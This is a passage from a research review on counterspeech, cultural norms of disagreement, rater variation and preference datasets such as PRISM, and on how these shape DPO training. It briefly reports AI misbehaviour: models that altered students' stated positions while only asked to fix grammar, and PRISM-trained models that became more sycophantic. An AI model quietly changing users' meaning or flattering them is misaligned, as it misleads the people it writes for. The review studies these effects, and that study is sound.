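The problem may extend beyond hostile threads. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Heavy use of the chatbot was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side, but people chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

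That explanation can't account for the second part of the study, in which three models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The revisions shifted the essays' meaning in much the same direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. One student had argued that America was not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the opposite and no longer supports the student's conclusion.

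Rewriting can also make an opinion stronger. In one example from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a model biased in favour of feminism turned a wry post about being called ugly for wanting a better world into a proud slogan. On a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), a classifier estimated the post's opinion at 0.70 before the rewrite and 0.97 after.

Shahid and colleagues found that co-written comments were no more alike in content than comments people wrote alone. By contrast, *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who wrote with AI suggestions covered a narrower range of topics. In the Indian and American experiment, everyone had to write at least 20 words before asking for help, so they had already decided what to say. A tool that offers suggestions while someone is still thinking can also influence that decision.

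DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen reply from the rejected one. Suppose a developer used rewrites like these as training data, with the model's version as the chosen reply and the person's draft as the rejected one. Raters would probably approve of most of the pairs, but if some rewrites had moved the writer's stated position toward the middle, the model would learn to do that too.

Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, saw a similar tension in a study of ten people. Participants answered three hateful posts alone, then again with a tool that suggested three replies based on their own ideas. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher on average for all five qualities measured, with the largest gain for empathy. Some of the improvement may have come from answering each post a second time. In interviews, though, participants also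 wanted to be able to express anger or disagree directly. The tool's instructions to the model ranked its guidelines above the user's input, so a user who wanted to write something like reply B may have had to work against the tool.

### Matching the reply to the attack

These experiments compare styles of reply but don't test whether some attacks call for a firmer answer. An earlier paper, *Towards Effective Counter-Responses* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2024), looked at this question. Six annotators read troll comments from Reddit and, for each one, picked their preferred reply from seven that GPT-3.5 had written using different strategies. Three strategies were gentle (engaging with the troll, ignoring them or exposing what they were doing) and four were confrontational (challenging, criticising or mocking the troll, or answering in kind).

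Across 875 comments, the annotators mostly wanted replies to challenge or criticise open trolling, such as aggression. For covert trolling, such as dragging a discussion off topic, they mostly preferred replies that engaged with the troll or exposed the tactic. The more covert the trolling, the more often they chose a gentle reply. The post on the community page attacks immigrants openly, so these annotators would probably have chosen reply B over reply A.

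This does not necessarily contradict the Indian and American preference for dialectical comments, because the two groups answered different questions. Lee, Song and colleagues told their annotators to choose the reply that best resonated with, changed or represented their views, and a person can like a firm reply but still consider a mild one more constructive.

The researchers then used the annotators' choices to build a system that predicts which strategy people would prefer and has GPT-3.5 follow it. Five evaluators judged its replies to 50 new comments. They gave it 4.25 out of 5 for constructiveness, compared with 4.03 for GPT-3.5 without guidance, whose replies were mostly gentle. Adapting to the attack therefore did only slightly better than consistent gentleness, and the test was small. A version of GPT-3.5 that was given all the strategies but no recommendation confronted most of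 the trolls and scored 3.03. It also scored about a point lower than the others for how well it defended the people under attack, even though firmness might be expected to help there.

The content of a firm reply may also matter. In *Echoes of Norms*, bystanders who opposed hate speech but rarely spoke up in public read a bot's replies to hateful posts. Each person saw eight kinds of reply, which combined a question or a statement, a positive or negative tone, and an appeal to reason or to emotion. Appeals to reason were relatively effective, especially in a positive tone. The emotional appeals included denouncing the poster and supporting the target. On this evidence, bystanders would get more from reply B's housing figure than from its opening charge of prejudice. The bot's weaker replies discouraged some bystanders from joining in and prompted others to step in themselves.

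### Disagreement about which posts are hostile

Raters may also disagree about a reply because they disagree about the post it answers. Someone who sees no attack on immigrants in the community post would find reply B needlessly harsh.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of disagreement across five countries where English is an official or main language: Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country labelled each of 1,580 posts as hateful or not, and the majority label was taken as that country's. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

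This apparently large cultural gap partly reflects disagreement between individuals. When the researchers ignored nationality and compared random groups of five annotators, the groups agreed on about 81% of posts, so much of the disagreement would remain even if every group had the same mix of countries. Nationality does add to it, since the gap between Singapore and South Africa was far too large to be chance.

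Local knowledge explains some of the differences. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled a post containing a slur for Aboriginal Australians as hateful, while majorities in Singapore and the United States did not. The researchers read 400 of the disputed posts and found that the most common cause of disagreement was sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. One sarcastic post was "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?"

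GPT-4's labels matched the American verdicts 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%. When asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", it matched the Singaporean verdicts slightly less often, at 73.3%. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need labels from local raters to find out.

### Ratings in other languages

Rating studies of replies in languages other than English are scarce and mostly small. Dencker and colleagues had three Danish students label 1,000 Danish tweets. Their agreement was 0.58 on what was hateful but only 0.36 on what was constructive, lower than the moderate 0.45 that the study's student raters reached on American tweets. The Danish raters were working in their own language, mostly on their own country's politics, but this did not make constructiveness easier to recognise. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the head of data collection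 decided any that remained, so the final labels do not show how often the raters disagreed.

For *PANDA* (2025), a Chinese dataset, four women chose the best of four replies to each hateful post and could then edit their choice. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) instead asked raters which reply would be most appropriate in the culture where they grew up. "Constructive" can mean either that a reply would help or that it fits the rater's culture. A Korean rater could think a reply would do some good but that nobody she knows would write anything so blunt.

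Some evidence suggests that bluntness matters. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) notes that speakers of French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid direct refusals because they seem impolite. This observation is about chatbots refusing harmful requests, but a reply that calls a neighbour's post prejudiced is also direct and may seem impolite for the same reason.

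LLM judges can fill the gap, but in the same evaluation their labels differed from human ones by more than 5% in six of the ten languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that models scored the same content highest in Hindi and Hebrew and lower in Italian, French and Spanish. If a judge adds the same bonus to every Hindi reply, the bonus cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula when two Hindi replies are compared. It would still distort a dataset that kept only replies above a fixed score, because more Hindi replies would pass.

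Other errors do not cancel out. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agreement between models and people was 0.49 when they compared answers and 0.31 when they scored them one at a time, with much lower agreement for Bengali and Odia. Comparison worked better in this evaluation, but separate scoring worked better for the strongest counterspeech judge, so the choice of method seems to depend on the model and the task. Researchers have also used a model called JudgeLM to rank counterspeech in several languages, but the review concludes that its reliability across them is unclear.

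*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared LLM judges with members of five African communities who rated AI-generated stories. The judges scored 35 to 45 points higher than the Xichangana raters, while two of the judges scored 14 to 16 points lower than the Kikuyu raters. A single correction for all African stories would therefore widen at least one of these gaps. The Xichangana raters also agreed poorly with one another, so the right scores for that community are uncertain.

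### A shared core or separate standards

Indian and American raters gave similar reasons, which is the best evidence that they share a core idea of what is constructive. For each country, the table shows each reason as a share of all the reasons raters ticked.

| Why the chosen comment was more constructive | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Offers solutions | 23% | 23% |
| Better logic and facts | 21% | 20% |
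| More relevant to the conversation | 20% | 17% |
| Balances different viewpoints | 18% | 21% |
| More polite and respectful | 18% | 19% |

Shahid and colleagues found no significant differences in length, politeness or features of argument between the comments people wrote in the two countries. Raters in both countries also preferred GPT-4's comments to human ones. If these results hold more widely, a developer could expect raters from many places to reject an insult like reply C and value a reply that addresses the problem.

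But people can share a list of criteria and still apply them differently. A rater who hears a direct accusation as rude and one who hears it as honest will judge "more polite" differently. Raters also cannot reward a reply for answering a slur they do not recognise. The reasons in the table came from a fixed list based on earlier, mostly Western research, plus a box for anything else. Using such a list would tend to make the two countries look alike. The case for a shared core is therefore fairly strong for broad criteria but weak for close choices such as A against B.

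A forced choice is good at detecting a preference between two particular texts. It avoids the problem of raters who score everything highly, and it lets researchers compare people's choices with a model's on the same material. But it can't show whether a rater thought both comments were good or both were useless, or what the rater would have written instead. In this case, GPT-4 had supplied both options.

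The choice of participants also limits the findings. The Indian participants read English threads and found the work through an international website. Their average age was 29, compared with 44 for the Americans, and the two groups read different threads. The Indian participants' answers are weak evidence of how people argue in Hindi or Tamil, or of how older Indians argue. Larger collections, such as PRISM's ratings of chatbot answers, cover more countries, but country is only a rough proxy for culture.

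Country averages can also hide differences between groups of raters. In the Indian group that compared logical and dialectical comments, 60% said they were against Islam and 28% supported it. Shahid and colleagues did not analyse the choices by religion, so we don't know whether Muslim raters found the dialectical comments as constructive as other raters did. If one Indian rater in ten had always chosen the logical comment and the rest had chosen the dialectical one 72% of the time, the overall figure would still have been 65%.

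## Observation of platforms: how norms of disagreement differ

Raters in an experiment usually don't belong to the community where the reply they're judging would appear. Indian and American raters most often called a comment constructive because it offered solutions, but the Reddit community (subreddit) r/depression has rules against giving advice. Another subreddit, r/science, removes personal anecdotes from people who aren't professionals. Reply A ends with "What has it been like for you?", which invites such anecdotes. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) quote these rules in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, a study of what 80 popular subreddits reward. Observational studies like theirs look at what people write where they normally argue, and at how others respond.

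### What a community is for

Wikipedia editors who disagree still have to produce a single article. De Kock and Vlachos reproduce part of a quarrel over the title "Climate change denial", in which one editor wrote that "Neutrality isn't about 'balancing' in the way incompetent or lazy journalists do." An editor who thinks that way might well see reply A's even-handedness as a fault.

Disputes that stayed out of mediation tended to balance hedging, such as "perhaps", with expressions of certainty. Rudeness was a poor predictor of which disputes would need a mediator. A model given only the first half of a dispute predicted mediation better than models that used toxicity or sentiment scores from the whole of it. None of the models predicted it well. Given the whole dispute, the best model scored 0.29 on a measure where guessing would score about 0.10.

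Editors of Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, also have to agree on one entry. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) covers 21 of their controversial threads. In these threads, editors most often disagreed by giving a counter-example (33% of posts), either a similar case or a rule of the site. Reply B uses its housing figure in much the same way.

On the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and ask others to argue them out of it. They mark any reply that changes their mind with a "delta", and moderators enforce the rules strictly. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) sorted the language of 5.8 million replies into six patterns of argument, such as personal experience, probability, or questioning whether a point is relevant. It then placed 22,493 regular users on two scales, from personal to impersonal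 and from abstract to concrete. Only about 1% of replies earn a delta. Impersonal, concrete arguers were 32% more likely than average to earn one, and personal, abstract arguers were 28% less likely.

Single replies that drew on personal experience also earned about 20% more deltas than average. Na and DeDeo explain that a personal story can often work, but people who succeed repeatedly tend to argue from causes and examples. Reply B's figure is impersonal and concrete, so it would suit r/ChangeMyView, where the poster would have asked for it. On the community page, nobody asked for the figure, and giving it means correcting the poster in front of the neighbours.

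### Contested posts that stay civil

A community can disagree a great deal without much hostility. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, measure disagreement and hostility separately. Controversiality is how likely people are to argue about what a post says. Toxicity attraction is the average toxicity of the comments a post receives. They call a post constructive conflict if it scores high on controversiality and low on toxicity attraction.

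They trained a small language model for each measure. They trained the controversiality model on 3,556 Wikipedia topics, ranging from "Snow leopard" to "Feminism", each rated by at least ten people. They trained the other model on 1.4 million posts in 50 subreddits, with five to ten direct comments per post, which OpenAI's moderation software had scored for toxicity. Its predictions on unseen posts had a correlation of 0.70 with the real scores.

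The toxicity of the post was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.26. Only 8% of posts were toxic, but 53% drew at least one toxic comment. Controversial posts tended to attract more abuse (a correlation of 0.48), though with many exceptions. Posts about student loans, marijuana, climate change, and AI and jobs were often contested but civil. Posts about abortion, race, LGBTQ+ rights and the war in Gaza drew hostility. The post on the community page is closer to this last group, because its writer questions whether some of the neighbours belong there.

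Controversial posts with a larger share of questions attracted less toxicity (−0.44). Hedging had a weaker link to lower toxicity (−0.16), and gratitude had hardly any (−0.06). The name-calling measure was linked to more toxicity (0.36), but it counts proper nouns, so a mention of "Kamala Harris" raises it even if nobody insults her.

The examples Seckin and colleagues give weaken their conclusion that careful wording can keep even divisive subjects civil. One post, "Hating someone for being gay is a lifestyle choice", ranks in the 99th percentile for toxicity attraction. They compare it with a post in the 33rd percentile, a polite question from someone unsure about their own gender. That question is only average for controversiality, and it differs from the first post in much more than tone.

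The first post also shows a risk of using low toxicity attraction to pick the chosen reply in a preference pair. That post sides with gay people and may attract abuse for that reason. Reply B would probably anger people who share the poster's view more than reply A would, so a developer would reject it because of who was reading. The model also takes only the text of a post as input, so it would give the same sentence the same score on r/Liberal as on r/Conservative.

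### Platforms, communities and the people in them

The best evidence that differences between platforms matter less than they seem to comes from *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024). They used Google's Perspective software to score about 500 million comments for toxicity. The comments covered 34 years and eight platforms, from the early discussion system Usenet to YouTube. On nearly every platform, longer conversations contained a larger share of toxic comments. But toxicity did not usually build up as a conversation went on, and participation fell similarly in toxic and non-toxic conversations. Avalle and colleagues therefore suggest that models trained on one platform may work on others.

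The amount of toxicity still varied widely. On Voat, a Reddit-like site with little moderation, 19% of comments in the news section were toxic, compared with 9% on Reddit's r/news, 7% for news on Twitter and YouTube, 6% for news on Facebook and 1% on r/science. The gap between r/news and r/science was larger than the gap between Reddit and Facebook on news. A tool that detects insults may well transfer from one platform to another, as Avalle and colleagues hope, but a model that has to choose between A and B needs information about more than rudeness, including whether moderators will delete a personal story.

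People also change their behaviour from one community to the next. In *From toxicity to conformity*, Alvisi, Popa and colleagues (2026) followed about 34,000 active Telegram users, each of whom had written at least 100 messages in two or more group chats. In English, Russian, Italian and Portuguese, the same person tended to be more toxic in the more toxic chat. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, but the researchers averaged the data in groups before calculating them, which removes most of the variation between individuals and makes people look more predictable than they are. When the researchers fitted a separate line for each user, most users' toxicity still rose with that of the chat.

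Alvisi and colleagues think anonymity may contribute to this. They cite a theory in social psychology that people who can't be identified rely more on their group's norms. Anonymity would then make a courteous group more courteous and an abusive one more abusive. They can't test the theory with their data, since most people on Telegram can use pseudonyms in every chat.

Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, found that the most toxic behaviour came from the most active users on Reddit but from the least active users on Wikipedia. A developer who recruits experienced members as raters, hoping they know the local norms, may therefore get quite different people on the two sites. The norms also drift. Before 2013, users of both sites became less toxic the longer they stayed, but after 2013 they became more toxic.

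### Politeness on Twitter and Weibo

Courtesy also depends on the language. For *Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo*, Li, Hickman and colleagues (2020) had native speakers rate 5,300 posts each from American Twitter and Weibo, a similar Chinese site, on a scale from −3 (most impolite) to +3. They then looked for the kinds of words that went with high and low ratings.

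Gratitude correlated with politeness ratings on both Twitter and Weibo, but the correlation was almost three times as large on Weibo. Slang, filler words and mentions of death were more strongly associated with low ratings on Weibo than on Twitter. Swearing was associated with low ratings on both.

The results for "you" matter most for a model that replies to people. Mandarin has an ordinary form, *nǐ*, and a respectful one, *nín*. On Weibo, the ordinary form was associated with impoliteness and the respectful one with politeness. Mandarin speakers often leave pronouns out, so an explicit "you" can sound like an interrogation. Question words were also associated with impoliteness on Weibo, whereas Reddit posts with more questions drew less abuse. Reply A ends with a question addressed to "you". If a developer translated English preference pairs into Mandarin word for word, some of the courteous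 replies could sound blunt.

This evidence is fairly thin. Only two people rated each post, all the posts date from 2014, and the raters judged politeness, not whether a post would help a quarrel. Li, Hickman and colleagues attribute many of the differences to China's collectivism and stricter social norms, but did not test those explanations. Developers also cannot apply the results to Japanese, Hindi or Arabic, which have their own ways of addressing people respectfully.

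### What upvotes reward

Votes on comments are convenient labels because platforms already hold millions of them. For *Identifying High-Quality Chinese News Comments Based on Multi-Target Text Matching Model* (2018), researchers labelled comments from the Chinese news service Toutiao as high quality if they had more than ten likes. An early joke under a popular article could pass that mark more easily than a careful comment under an obscure one.

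Goyal and colleagues used GPT-4o to name up to three qualities that might explain why each of 16,000 Reddit comments was highly upvoted. Humour and relatability came up in nearly every subreddit. Two people checked a sample and found that 77% of the named qualities were present in the comments.

The researchers then scored comments on an automatic measure that combined supportiveness, agreement and politeness. Among subreddits with statistically significant results, comments that scored higher on this measure were less likely to be big successes in 76% of subreddits in 2016 and 82% in 2022. On r/science in 2016, however, they were far more likely to succeed. A model trained on votes from all of Reddit might learn to make jokes instead of calming people down.

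People who vote on comments also favour their own side. *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (2020), an analysis of 61 million comments on the *Guardian* newspaper's website, reports that readers upvoted comments about their preferred party more often than comments about the Conservatives. The Canadian crowd workers also favoured comments they agreed with, but they had at least been asked about constructiveness, whereas nobody tells voters what to judge. If most voters on the community page resent the newcomers, reply B will do badly however good its figure is.

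Users of r/ChangeMyView award a delta to a reply that changes their mind, so votes there can be compared with changed minds. The table shows how each pattern of argument affected a reply's chance of a delta and its number of upvotes, compared with the average reply. It also gives upvotes on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in rationality and artificial intelligence.

| Main pattern in the reply | Chance of a delta | Upvotes, r/ChangeMyView | Upvotes, LessWrong |
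|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and examples | +23.0% | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| Personal experience | +19.7% | +0.29 | +0.54 |
| Probability | +15.4% | −0.01 | −0.37 |
| Definitions | −18.5% | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Questioning relevance | −19.4% | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Deduction | −20.2% | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Votes and deltas mostly agree. The exception is arguing from probability, which changed minds more often than average but earned no extra votes, and LessWrong readers marked it down. Reply B's "nine in ten" is roughly that kind of argument. The agreement on the other patterns may also be partly due to r/ChangeMyView's purpose, since its readers come to see people persuaded. *Guardian* readers don't have that reason to vote for a comment that might persuade a Conservative.

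Votes are more useful for ruling out abuse. Avalle and colleagues found that, among clearly toxic comments, the more toxic ones did not get more likes. In Goyal and colleagues' sample, GPT-4o classified fewer than 1% of the highly upvoted comments as undeserving of their votes, usually because of offensive language or personal attacks. A model trained on votes might therefore learn the easy comparison, preferring A to C.

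### Who is there, and why a thread calms down

People choose their communities, and this affects every comparison between them. Users of r/ChangeMyView have chosen a forum meant for changing one's mind, so an argument that works on them may fail on someone who has just told the neighbours to go home. Alvisi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following the same person between chats. But the chats differ in subject as well as in norms, and someone who swears about football and is courteous about tax may be responding to the subject rather than to each chat's norms.

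People who stay silent or leave don't appear in the data. Avalle and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity could keep people from joining a conversation even if it doesn't drive out those already in it. Deleted comments are missing too. Seckin and colleagues removed them before measuring toxicity, so a subreddit whose moderators delete every insult would look the same as one where nobody posts insults.

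These studies also cannot establish what calmed a thread. Even if hostility usually fell after replies like A, people may write such replies mostly when a quarrel is already dying down, or in communities where quarrels rarely last. The poster may have gone to bed, or a moderator may have sent a private warning. To find out whether the reply reduced hostility, researchers would have to randomly assign which hostile posts receive it.

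## Preference and counterspeech datasets: who wrote and rated the replies

A developer who can't recruit raters can download datasets of other people's judgments. Preference datasets record which of several replies people liked best. The larger ones draw on thousands of raters, but most of the messages being replied to are questions to a chatbot. Counterspeech datasets pair each hateful post with a reply, but sometimes only a handful of people have checked the replies.

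### Who rated the replies in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is a preference dataset about values and controversial subjects. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people between 22 November and 22 December 2023 through Prolific, which also supplied the Indian and American raters of logical and dialectical comments. Participants first described their background and how they wanted AI to behave. They then held about six conversations each: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country.

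The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, replied to it. The participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, offering two versions of each later reply. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidance on what makes a reply good, because they wanted people to apply their own standards.

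PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, the figure often given for its coverage, but lived in only 38. At least 37 of the birth countries are therefore represented only by people who had left them. That may help in judging replies about immigrants, since some of the raters are immigrants themselves, but their ratings are weak evidence of opinion in the countries they left.

Kirk and colleagues recruited about 300 people each from Britain and the United States, together two-fifths of the total, and matched each group to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited the rest through 33 smaller studies in other countries. The instructions were in English and participants had to be fluent in it, so 99% of the text is English. Overall, the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

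Kirk and colleagues also tested the effect of letting a narrower group decide. They had random groups of 100 Americans pick the model they rated highest, then checked how well that model suited everyone else. When all 100 were white, their pick suited the American sample as a whole better than a representative group's pick did, but it suited non-white participants worse. A developer looking only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the four on offer.

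### Reasoning, personal stories and toxicity

In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used PRISM to find out which features people prefer in a reply. They ran the opening messages and the models' replies from 7,960 English conversations through Google Jigsaw's Perspective software. Perspective estimated the probability that each reply was toxic and that it had each of several bridging attributes, features thought to help people talk across divides.

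Affinity means pointing to shared interests or outlooks, compassion means showing concern for someone's feelings, and curiosity means asking questions to understand a person or idea better. A nuanced comment includes several points of view or useful context, and a respectful one shows appreciation or accepts that another person has a valid point. A personal story supports a claim with the writer's own experience. Reasoning has the same definition as Jigsaw's standard for constructive comments, which rules out provocation. Reply A would probably score well for nuance, compassion and curiosity. Reply B gives a reason, but its accusation of prejudice might lower its reasoning score.

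Kyrychenko and colleagues then fitted two kinds of statistical model, one predicting whether a reply scored highest among those offered and the other predicting the logarithm of its score. Both accounted for differences between participants and between the language models that wrote the replies. Reasoning and nuance scores had a correlation of about 0.9, so the researchers multiplied them into one measure. Asterisks in the table mark estimates that did not reach the researchers' threshold for strong evidence.

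| Attribute of the reply | Coefficient for top choice | Odds of top choice after a 0.1 rise | Coefficient for log score | Score after a 0.1 rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning × nuance | 1.036 | ×1.11 | 1.217 | +13% |
| Toxicity | 0.729 | ×1.08 | −0.659 | −6% |
| Curiosity | 0.324 | ×1.03 | −0.159 | −2% |
| Affinity | 0.129* | ×1.01 | −0.023* | −0.2% |
| Respect | −0.095* | ×0.99 | −0.057* | −0.6% |
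| Compassion | −0.097* | ×0.99 | 0.176 | +2% |
| Personal story | −0.441 | ×0.96 | −0.650 | −6% |

The percentages in the table differ from the published ones, which come from a faulty conversion. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that a rise of 0.1 in reasoning and nuance increases the odds of being the top choice by 18%. They got this by dividing the increase for a rise from 0 to 1, about 182%, by ten. In this kind of model, equal steps multiply the odds instead of adding to them, so a rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^(0.1 × 1.036), or about 1.11, an increase of 11%. A reply with a 25% chance of coming first would then have a 27% chance. The same mistake makes the toxicity effect on top choice look larger (10.7% instead of 7.6%) and the personal-story effect smaller (3.6% instead of 4.3%). It does not affect the coefficients.

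Reasoning with nuance was the best predictor of both outcomes, and its effect on top choice was about twice as large in conversations on controversial subjects (1.453) as in unguided ones (0.766). In the controversial conversations, respect was associated with lower scores (−0.363). These results give reply B mild support and are consistent with the Canadian newspaper study, where substance mattered more than courtesy.

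The result for personal stories may not apply to comments people write themselves. On r/ChangeMyView, replies that drew on personal experience changed minds more often than average. But a chatbot has no personal experience, so readers may reasonably feel deceived when it tells a story about losing a job. A developer who used PRISM to train a tool that rewrites people's drafts might teach it to remove the personal stories that readers would have found most convincing.

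The raters also differed from one another. White participants gave more credit for reasoning and nuance than others did, a difference of 0.305 in the coefficient for log score. People who wanted AI to reflect their own values or culture gave less credit for reasoning and nuance (−0.294) and more for curiosity (0.220). Reasoning would therefore look somewhat less popular in a sample with fewer white raters.

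### Why a disliked reply can still come first

More toxic replies were more likely to be the top choice but received lower scores on average. This can happen if raters are divided. Suppose ten people see four replies to the post on the community page, three mild and one that calls the poster a bigot. Four people enjoy the blunt reply and give it 90, and the other six give it 10. All ten give the mild replies about 70, with small differences. The blunt reply averages 42, far below the others, but it comes first for four people, while the three mild replies share the other six first places.

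This matters for DPO because its loss uses only which reply won, so the result depends on how the developer turns scores into pairs. If the developer pairs each person's top choice with each of the other three replies, the four people who liked the blunt reply produce 12 pairs that favour it. The other six people produce only 6 pairs that count against it, because their remaining pairs compare two mild replies. DPO would then learn from twice as many pairs for the blunt reply as against it, even though most raters hated it. If the developer instead used every comparison implied by the scores, 12 pairs would favour the blunt reply and 18 would count against it.

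Kyrychenko and colleagues found that people whose own messages were more toxic gave higher scores to toxic replies. This suggests that disagreement among raters may explain the study's result, though they did not test that. They suggest that personalising a model to such users could create a loop of growing hostility. The models also tended to match the user's tone. More toxic messages drew more toxic replies, though also more compassionate ones.

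The logarithm may explain part of the disagreement between the two results. On a log scale, a fall from 10 to 1 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 10, so a few raters who pushed the slider to "Terrible" could lower the estimate a lot. The effect of toxicity on top choice is also less certain than the effect of reasoning. It was clear in the combined data and in the controversial conversations, but not in the other two conversation types. Its credible interval runs from 0.259 to 1.195, so a 0.1 rise in toxicity could multiply the odds by 1.03 to 1.13.

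Counting pairs can show which way a dataset leans, but not how a model trained on it will behave. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 of the original participants to try models trained on PRISM. The models had become wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. Perspective's attributes don't directly measure any of these changes.

### How far to trust Perspective's scores

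A reply can get a high toxicity score without being rude. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. The software scores a text without the conversation around it or any information about who is speaking to whom. Earlier research had found that it labels counterspeech as hateful, and in Jigsaw's own early tests it rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic merely for naming an identity. Reply B mentions prejudice and people's place of birth, so it could lose points in the same way.

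That suggests another explanation for the toxicity result. A model that answers a question about abortion or gay rights has to use words that one that declines can avoid. Its reply might therefore get a higher toxicity score, and raters might prefer it because it answered. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered the scores raters gave replies in PRISM.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyzed PRISM without using Perspective. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other in each pair of replies. They trained a small network to describe each difference with about four features out of 32. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers calculated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

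PRISM replies that used a neutral, formal tone and avoided inflammatory language won 9 percentage points more often. Replies that addressed a question about abortion with real information won 11 points more often. Replies that declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial subject won 14 points less often, but those that asserted a definite opinion also won 8 points less often. These results suggest that PRISM's raters preferred informative answers to heated ones. Perspective might still score an informative answer about a contested subject as mildly toxic.

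The same analysis covered six other datasets, whose raters had conflicting preferences. Reddit users favoured slang, preferred anecdotes or encouragement to practical guidance, and slightly preferred jokes to advice. Raters in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, disliked informality and jokes. Developers often mix datasets like these, which would give a model conflicting signals about jokes.

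Researchers will soon be unable to score new replies with Perspective. As of early December 2026 it still works for existing users, but it will shut down after 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February and is not helping users move to another service. Kyrychenko and colleagues have put their data and code online, so others can still rerun the regressions.

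Comparisons of Perspective scores over time were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the software without always telling users. When researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, it labelled 49% fewer of them toxic. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so others can still study how it scored them.

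### What the raters said they wanted

PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a FAccT conference paper, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, followed by friendliness and care at 23% and politeness at 22%.

Most people who asked for truthfulness just wrote words like "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts. A smaller group mentioned science or peer review, and some wanted facts even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect.

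Reply B's housing figure would satisfy some of these people, but someone who wants sources would ask where "nine in ten" came from. Someone who wants all sides might prefer reply A, which says that both groups deserve a hearing. If a developer asked raters to pick the more truthful reply, they would apply different tests, but their choices would all be recorded under the same label.

Raters may also misjudge which reply is accurate. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found factual claims in 12, with at least one error in 9. In two cases, the participant had picked the reply with the most mistakes.

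Participants disagreed about other wishes. Of the roughly 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who brought up safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. More troublingly for counterspeech, 18% of all participants did not want an AI to be biased or try to influence people's opinions, and a bot that posts reply B is meant to influence opinions. Some of those participants might accept such a reply from a neighbour but object to it from a machine.

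People with a postgraduate or professional degree were also 11 percentage points less likely to ask for politeness. PRISM overrepresents educated people, so it may understate how much the public cares about courtesy. These estimates are rough. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention politeness may take it for granted. Agreement between the two people who coded a subset of the answers was moderate, at 0.49. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also warn that the sample covers little of the Global South.

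### When the candidate replies are nearly identical

Recruiting a wider range of raters doesn't help if they must all choose between four versions of the same reply. If every candidate on the community page resembled reply A, a resident who would have chosen B could only pick the best-worded version of A. The dataset would then show no disagreement between that resident and a neighbour who preferred A.

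In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how common this problem is by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that the researchers had selected to reflect different values. The replies contrasted religion and tradition with reason and social change, and economic and physical security with personal freedom and self-expression.

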